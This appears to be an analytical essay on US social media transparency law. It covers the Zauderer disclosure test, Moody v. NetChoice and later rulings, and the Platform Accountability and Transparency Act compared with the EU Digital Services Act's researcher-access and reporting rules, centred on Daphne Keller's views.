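Goldman agrees with Keller about the danger but is much more hostile to disclosure mandates. In *Zauderer & Compelled Editorial Transparency* (2023), where he thanks Keller for her comments, he argued that the Zauderer test does not fit editorial disclosures at all. The 1985 case was about a lawyer's ads, and moderation rules extend far beyond advertising. He has also called such rules a censorship tool, because regulators can threaten to investigate publishers whose decisions they dislike.

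Goldman's reading of the original case is persuasive, but most courts have not followed it. According to Just Security, every federal appeals court that has considered whether the Zauderer test extends beyond advertising has said that it does. Keller's position fits those decisions better, because a court could apply the lenient Zauderer test to simple facts, such as a platform's published rules, and still strike down a disclosure duty that would change what the platform lets people say.

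The Knight First Amendment Institute (2023), a free speech organization at Columbia University, also told the Supreme Court that Texas and Florida could not force platforms to carry speech. But it warned the justices against interpreting the First Amendment in a way that would block laws serving First Amendment values. It considered Texas's explanation requirement valid and Florida's invalid.

The two laws differ in ways that could justify this. Florida required a thorough rationale and let users sue for up to $100,000 per claim. Texas required only a reason, and its attorney general could seek a court order against a platform that failed to give one. The Texas rule was therefore much less expensive to break. But the attorney general was Paxton, so the Texas law seems to carry a greater risk of political abuse.

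*First Amendment — Platform Transparency* (2024), a Harvard Law Review comment, examines the version of PATA introduced in 2023. It begins with Louis Brandeis, who wanted banks to disclose information so that investors could judge how safe their money was. The analogy has the weakness that Keller found in the food cases. Requiring a platform to justify its speech rules may change what millions of people can say, whereas a bank that has to reveal its fees may just lower them. PATA was better motivated than the Texas and Florida laws and had no must-carry provisions, but those differences would not by themselves answer the constitutional objection.

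### What *Moody* decided

The Supreme Court had agreed to review the explanation requirements but not the states' other disclosure rules. Keller expected its ruling to effectively decide whether the other rules were constitutional too. Goldman had described three possible rulings in *My Amicus Brief in Moody v. NetChoice and NetChoice v. Paxton* (2023). The Court could narrow the Zauderer test, decide that it did not apply here, or extend it to editorial disclosures. He feared that extending it would encourage censorship.

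In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the First Amendment can protect a platform's choices about which views to carry. But it vacated both appeals court rulings and sent the cases back, because the trade groups had challenged the Florida and Texas laws as a whole and nobody had established which services the laws covered or how they would affect each one.

Citing *Zauderer*, the Court gave the lower courts one question to answer about the explanation requirements for each covered service: "whether the required disclosures unduly burden expression." This was closest to the outcome Goldman feared. However, the Court did not explain why a test from an advertising case should apply to moderation, and it did not decide whether the explanation requirements were valid. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*.

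Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* concluded that the ruling left "ample space" for transparency requirements. Just Security was similarly hopeful about carefully written laws and named PATA as an example. That is a reasonable reading of one sentence in the ruling, but the sentence is also consistent with Keller's argument. It concerns the burden on expression, and a duty that leads a platform to ban paintings burdens expression even if compliance costs very little. The Court did not say whether effects on users' speech should count.

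### The disclosure rulings since *Moody*

X, formerly Twitter, sued over a California law that required social media companies to report their terms of service and explain how they handled categories such as hate speech, disinformation and harassment. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the reports on those categories went beyond commercial facts, because a company would have to say whether it thought a category should be defined and banned. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that this part of the law would probably fail. California could have asked companies whether they moderated certain kinds of speech without making them publish definitions.

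Keller had predicted on the podcast that courts would strike down the California law because it put extra burdens on platforms that hosted speech lawmakers disliked. In a note to *My Senate Testimony About Platform Transparency* (2022), she had suggested, too hopefully, that the largest platforms might be too embarrassed to sue over American transparency duties when they already faced similar ones in Europe. X sued over the California law even though it was already subject to the DSA's heaviest duties.

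In August 2024, a few weeks before the X ruling, the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of another California law, which made businesses report whether their products could expose children to harmful content. The court objected that companies would have to give opinions about other people's speech. These were fairly easy cases, because the state had chosen the topics. A neutral requirement to report the number of removals and appeals would raise few of the same objections, though it could still lead a platform to simplify its rules.

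*First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap* (Branum, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls disclosures that burden editorial decisions "speech about speech" and links to Keller's paper. Branum applies the same analysis to AI developers, suggesting that courts would probably apply the Zauderer test to a notice that a chatbot's answers come from AI, but might apply strict scrutiny to a requirement that developers disclose how they train their models to avoid hate speech.

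The Second Circuit has been more welcoming to neutral rules. Eugene Volokh, the professor who had uncovered the forged court orders, was challenging a New York law on "hateful conduct" before the court. Moderation policies might be controversial, the judges said, but "the fact that they are what they are is not." They said the law should survive under the Zauderer test if it let platforms describe their policies in their own terms, but would fail if it made them use the state's definition of hateful conduct. New York's highest court then decided that the law did not require platforms to refer to that definition.

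The Second Circuit's distinction is helpful guidance for legislators, but it does not fully answer Keller's argument. It identifies a state that expresses its preferences openly, while her paper was mainly about subtler pressure. Suppose a state requires every platform to describe its policy on nudity and publish detailed figures on how it enforces each exception. The state has expressed no opinion about nudity, but a platform could still save money by removing the exceptions.

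A federal trial court in Arkansas came closer to her concern by considering the effect on people other than the company that had to make the disclosure. The state wanted platforms to give parents a dashboard showing how their children used social media. To do this, a platform would have to find out the age of everyone who visited, including people without accounts. The judge held that this was unduly burdensome even under the Zauderer test, partly because it would probably discourage speech to and from those visitors.

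Politicians have continued to describe control over moderation as transparency. In January 2025, Route Fifty's *Missouri rule would require algorithm ‘transparency’ on social media* reported on a regulation proposed by Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general. Bailey invoked consumer protection law to let Missourians "control the content they consume on social media." Giving users that choice goes well beyond informing them about a service. A court could easily miss the difference if it asked only whether the rule protected consumers.

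Thompson (2026) favors a uniform federal standard, partly because it would show that platforms make most moderation decisions in good faith. A single standard would also spare companies from conflicting state demands. But Keller has warned since 2021 that uniform reporting could produce uniform speech rules, and a federal mistake would affect the whole country.

The Florida case is still unresolved. In its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of Florida wrote in June that the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the law was viewpoint-based, but it refused to rule for either side without a trial. According to NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida’s SB 7072*, the judge also rejected Florida's central argument that the First Amendment does not apply to websites' editorial decisions.

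## Data access law since 2022 and Keller's later views

Senator Coons has introduced the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (PATA) three times since Keller testified. He introduced S. 5339 on 21 December 2022, and it expired when that Congress ended two weeks later. In June 2023 he introduced S. 1876 with three Republicans and two other Democrats, but that bill also expired.

The current version is S. 3292, the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025). Coons and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 1 December 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. In August 2026 it was still there with no vote scheduled, according to Modern Action's tracking page, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. It will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

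Announcing the bill, Coons said, "We cannot let Big Tech grade its own homework." Keller had used similar words at the 2022 hearing. The announcement, Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026), names nine endorsing organizations, including Mozilla and the American Psychological Association, and quotes praise from Brandon Silverman, but does not mention Keller. Her qualified support for the 2021 draft does not show that she supports this version, which differs in several of the parts she criticized.

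### The bill and Keller's 2022 requests

S. 3292 appears to keep most of the 2023 bill. PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary of the newer bill, describes the same size threshold, the same eligible researchers and much the same public disclosures. The 2023 text is therefore a reasonable guide to the details, although the rules on scraping seem to have changed.

The 2022 version of the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, published by Coons's office, had a section amending the Communications Decency Act, which contains Section 230. The 2023 bill dropped that section, as Keller had wanted. If a platform withheld data, the FTC could treat the refusal as an unfair or deceptive practice, and the researcher could ask a court to order access. Modern Action's *Understanding S3292* reports that the current bill does not amend Section 230 either.

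The bill also meets her request on size. The threshold is now 50 million monthly US users, up from 25 million in the draft, and the 2023 text lets the FTC vary the public reporting duties by platform size and services. On Keller's minimum figures from 2022, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Pinterest would still meet the threshold, but Reddit, LinkedIn and Discord no longer would. Wikipedia would also meet it but is probably exempt for other reasons.

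X might also fall below the user threshold. Keller put it at more than 38 million users when it was Twitter, but that figure was a lower bound, so X could still meet the threshold. A transparency law that missed X would leave out a company whose moderation people argue about constantly. The 33 million threshold that Keller derived from the DSA would have covered it.

The bill includes some of the surveillance protections Keller asked for. Under the 2023 text, "no government entity may seek access" to platform data from a researcher who received it through the program. Anyone affiliated with a law enforcement or intelligence agency cannot apply, and researchers may not pass the data to a third party for any reason. Policy Soup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* mentions that S. 3292 also withholds data from government requests.

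In 2022, Keller left open the question of what happens when a researcher reads what looks like a confession to selling drugs. Under these rules, the researcher could not tell the police. That protects the user, but the rule would be hard to follow if the message were a credible threat to kill someone. The 2023 bill allows platforms to act to protect life and physical safety, but it has no matching exception for researchers.

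The 2023 text also lacks the general statement Keller wanted, that nothing in the law weakens the Fourth Amendment or the Stored Communications Act. Its limits on government access do not apply to what platforms would have to publish. The FTC would require platforms to maintain a searchable public collection of posts that had reached at least 10,000 people or came from major accounts, which could include accounts with as few as 25,000 followers. Platforms would update it within 24 hours where practicable. Police could search the collection too, so Keller's concern about giving them a ready-made monitoring tool still applies.

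Legal protection for scraping is another partial success. The 2023 bill kept the draft's safe harbor for journalists and researchers, which would block both civil claims and prosecution. Information could count as public even if people had to log in to see it.

Researchers who scrape platforms risk being sued. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly for scraping the site. The nonprofit had published critical research about hate speech on X. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, but a small organization may not be able to afford even a lawsuit it wins. In *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, Nadine Farid Johnson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's policy director, said that journalists and researchers still work "under the threat of serious legal liability".

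S. 3292 seems to have a narrower safe harbor. According to PolicyRisk, it protects against lawsuits by platforms but does not cover the collection of biometric or genetic data, obscene images or intimate images known to be nonconsensual. The same exclusions appear in the U.S. Senate's *Establishing a Safe Harbor for Research on Platforms*, an amendment that Coons drafted in 2025 for a bill on child sexual exploitation. The amendment was probably the model for the safe harbor in S. 3292.

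If so, the narrower wording has advantages. The amendment would stop only platforms from suing, so users could still sue a careless scraper. Scraping within its rules would not count as unauthorized access, which deals with the main threat under the federal anti-hacking law. The government could not force a researcher or journalist to hand over scraped information about a person it was investigating. And the agency writing the regulations could not redefine "journalism" or "matters of public concern", which would make it harder for a hostile official to exclude critics.

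Both texts leave open two gaps from the 2021 draft. Platforms could still block scrapers or close their accounts, and researchers could still unmask a public figure who uses a pseudonym.

The bills also only partly meet Keller's request for access beyond universities. The 2023 bill opened the NSF program to researchers at US nonprofits, and PolicyRisk reports that S. 3292 does the same. Civil society groups could apply, and in principle nonprofit newsrooms could too. Reporters at commercial newspapers could not, and would have to rely on scraping and the public disclosures.

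### What the disclosures would include

Some of the 2023 bill's less prominent provisions would help with problems Keller had raised earlier. Platforms would have to publish representative samples of public posts, including one weighted by how often people saw each post. They would also have to publish "data dictionaries" describing their important data sets. Keller had complained in 2021 that almost nobody knew exactly what to ask for, and the dictionaries would help researchers write much better requests by showing them what data a company holds.

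The moderation statistics required by the bill match Keller's priorities less closely. Her first priorities were removals, appeals and successful appeals, but its list does not mention appeals. Platforms would have to report the number of government orders and the average time they took to act on them, but not how often they refused or whether a court reviewed the order, both of which she had wanted to know. The FTC might be able to add these items.

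The bill calls for estimates of prevalence, which are expensive to produce, broken down by policy, place and demographic group. To produce those breakdowns, a platform has to know or guess who its users are. The bill directs the FTC to protect reasonable expectations of privacy and lets it withhold information for that purpose, so the agency would have to decide how to balance privacy against accurate figures for small groups.

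The bill also leaves deleted posts to the FTC, which would only have to "provide guidance" about them. The 2023 text does little to address Harper's fear that an administration could favor research that suited its politics. A project must have scientific merit and serve the public interest, and the NSF may not reject applicants for their political affiliation. But those criteria are broad, and a researcher who suspected political bias could not appeal, because the bill bars courts from reviewing the decision to approve or reject a project.

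### Researcher access under the DSA

The EU already has a working law of this kind. Article 40 of the DSA covers platforms and search engines above the law's threshold of 45 million users, and it sets different rules for public and nonpublic data.

Researchers need vetted access to get nonpublic data. They must belong to a research organization, which can be a university or a nonprofit body whose main purpose is scientific research. They must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, or examine how well platforms are reducing those risks.

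Researchers apply for data to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. They can apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision. For many of the largest companies, that country is Ireland. If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative.

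The DSA has applied in full since February 2024, but its detailed rules on vetted access took effect only on 29 October 2025, about a month before Coons introduced S. 3292. The rules give examples of data researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw and archives of moderated content. The archives could let outsiders check removal decisions for mistakes and bias, as Keller has wanted since 2021.

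For data that anyone can see on the site, researchers apply directly to the platform and need no regulator's approval. They don't have to belong to a research organization, though they must be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks. Platforms must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. This route is open to more people than vetted access, but it lets the company being studied handle the application.

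In October 2025 the European Commission said in preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok might have made their procedures for requesting public data too burdensome, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies could contest the findings.

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. The decision covered X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive as well as researcher access, so the amount does not show how large a fine for obstructing researchers alone would be. One of the Commission's objections was that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. X had relied on the same kind of ban when it sued a nonprofit for scraping in California.

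The DSA thus goes further than PATA in a way that matters to Keller, because it makes platforms provide the data. PATA's safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits but leave them to get around a platform's technical barriers on their own. The DSA's weakness is that researchers may have to wait for regulators to act, and a study of an election is much less useful if the data arrive a year later.

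### The compliant speech platform

Besides giving researchers access to data, the DSA requires large platforms to publish transparency reports twice a year and pay for annual independent audits. Platforms must also explain individual moderation decisions to the users affected and send copies of these explanations, without personal data, to a public database that has collected billions of them.

Keller argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, a 2024 essay for the legal site Lawfare, that audits and standardized reporting may push platforms toward uniform moderation that is easy to count.

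An auditor can check whether a company answered complaints on time much more easily than whether a moderator understood a joke. A company that has to pass an audit every year therefore has a reason to spend its money on what the auditor can check. The common templates that platforms have had to use since July 2025 to collect data for their EU reports add to the pressure. A platform with an unusual rule that fits none of the categories can either translate its decisions into the official terms or replace the rule with one that fits.

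This is a more detailed version of the warning Keller gave in 2021, and the DSA makes it less hypothetical because platforms now have to do the work. But it does not confirm the warning. Confirming it would take evidence that platforms changed their speech rules because of the reporting duties, such as a comparison of their rules before and after the DSA that accounted for other causes.

Meta's recent history suggests that other causes can be stronger. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful speech, even though it was subject to the DSA's heaviest duties. In the announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation League blamed the change for a large increase in antisemitic harassment of Jewish members of Congress on Facebook. Meta said it wanted simpler rules, the direction Keller predicted, but it gave free expression as the reason, not the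 burden of reporting.

There is also a good case for the DSA's reporting rules. People can't effectively challenge a removal if they don't know why it happened, and Keller's own work with Leerssen found that users almost never contested copyright takedowns. The DSA gives users an explanation, a right to complain to the platform and access to an outside dispute body. Common categories also make it possible to compare companies, which Silverman had asked for. The law does not make platforms adopt the same rules, so a platform can keep its exceptions for art and medicine and report on them in a standard format.

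That seems a sufficient defense of telling users why their posts came down. It is a weaker defense of the audits and detailed templates, because a platform that is free to keep a complicated rule may still find it too expensive to keep. Keller's proposal to test new duties on the largest companies first would help, since Congress could see from the DSA's results which reports people use before it copies them.

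### The 2026 testimony

Keller returned to the Senate on 18 March 2026, this time before the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chaired and where S. 3292 was pending. The hearing was about Section 230, which had turned 30. Keller asked the senators to be "realistic about the significant value it provides" and warned that losing it would probably cause harm.

Keller said the law was "not sacrosanct" but she had not yet seen an alternative she thought would be better, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*. She recommended data privacy legislation and measures to support interoperability and middleware, which is software from other companies that lets users choose how to filter or rank what they see on a platform.

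These proposals could give users more control without the government deciding what platforms should remove. They also raise some of the problems Keller identified in researcher access. A middleware company may need to read posts by a user's friends, who never agreed to share anything with it. A good privacy law could set limits for both these companies and researchers, which would leave Congress less to work out separately in PATA.

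Farid Johnson also testified, agreeing on privacy and interoperability and asking Congress to pass a safe harbor for researchers. But she said that if lawmakers changed Section 230, they should make its protection conditional on companies meeting other standards, including transparency. Keller had urged senators in 2022 not to tie Section 230 protection to transparency. Her "lottery" objection would apply much more strongly to a general condition than to the clause in the PATA draft, which applied only when a failure to share data had contributed significantly to the harm.
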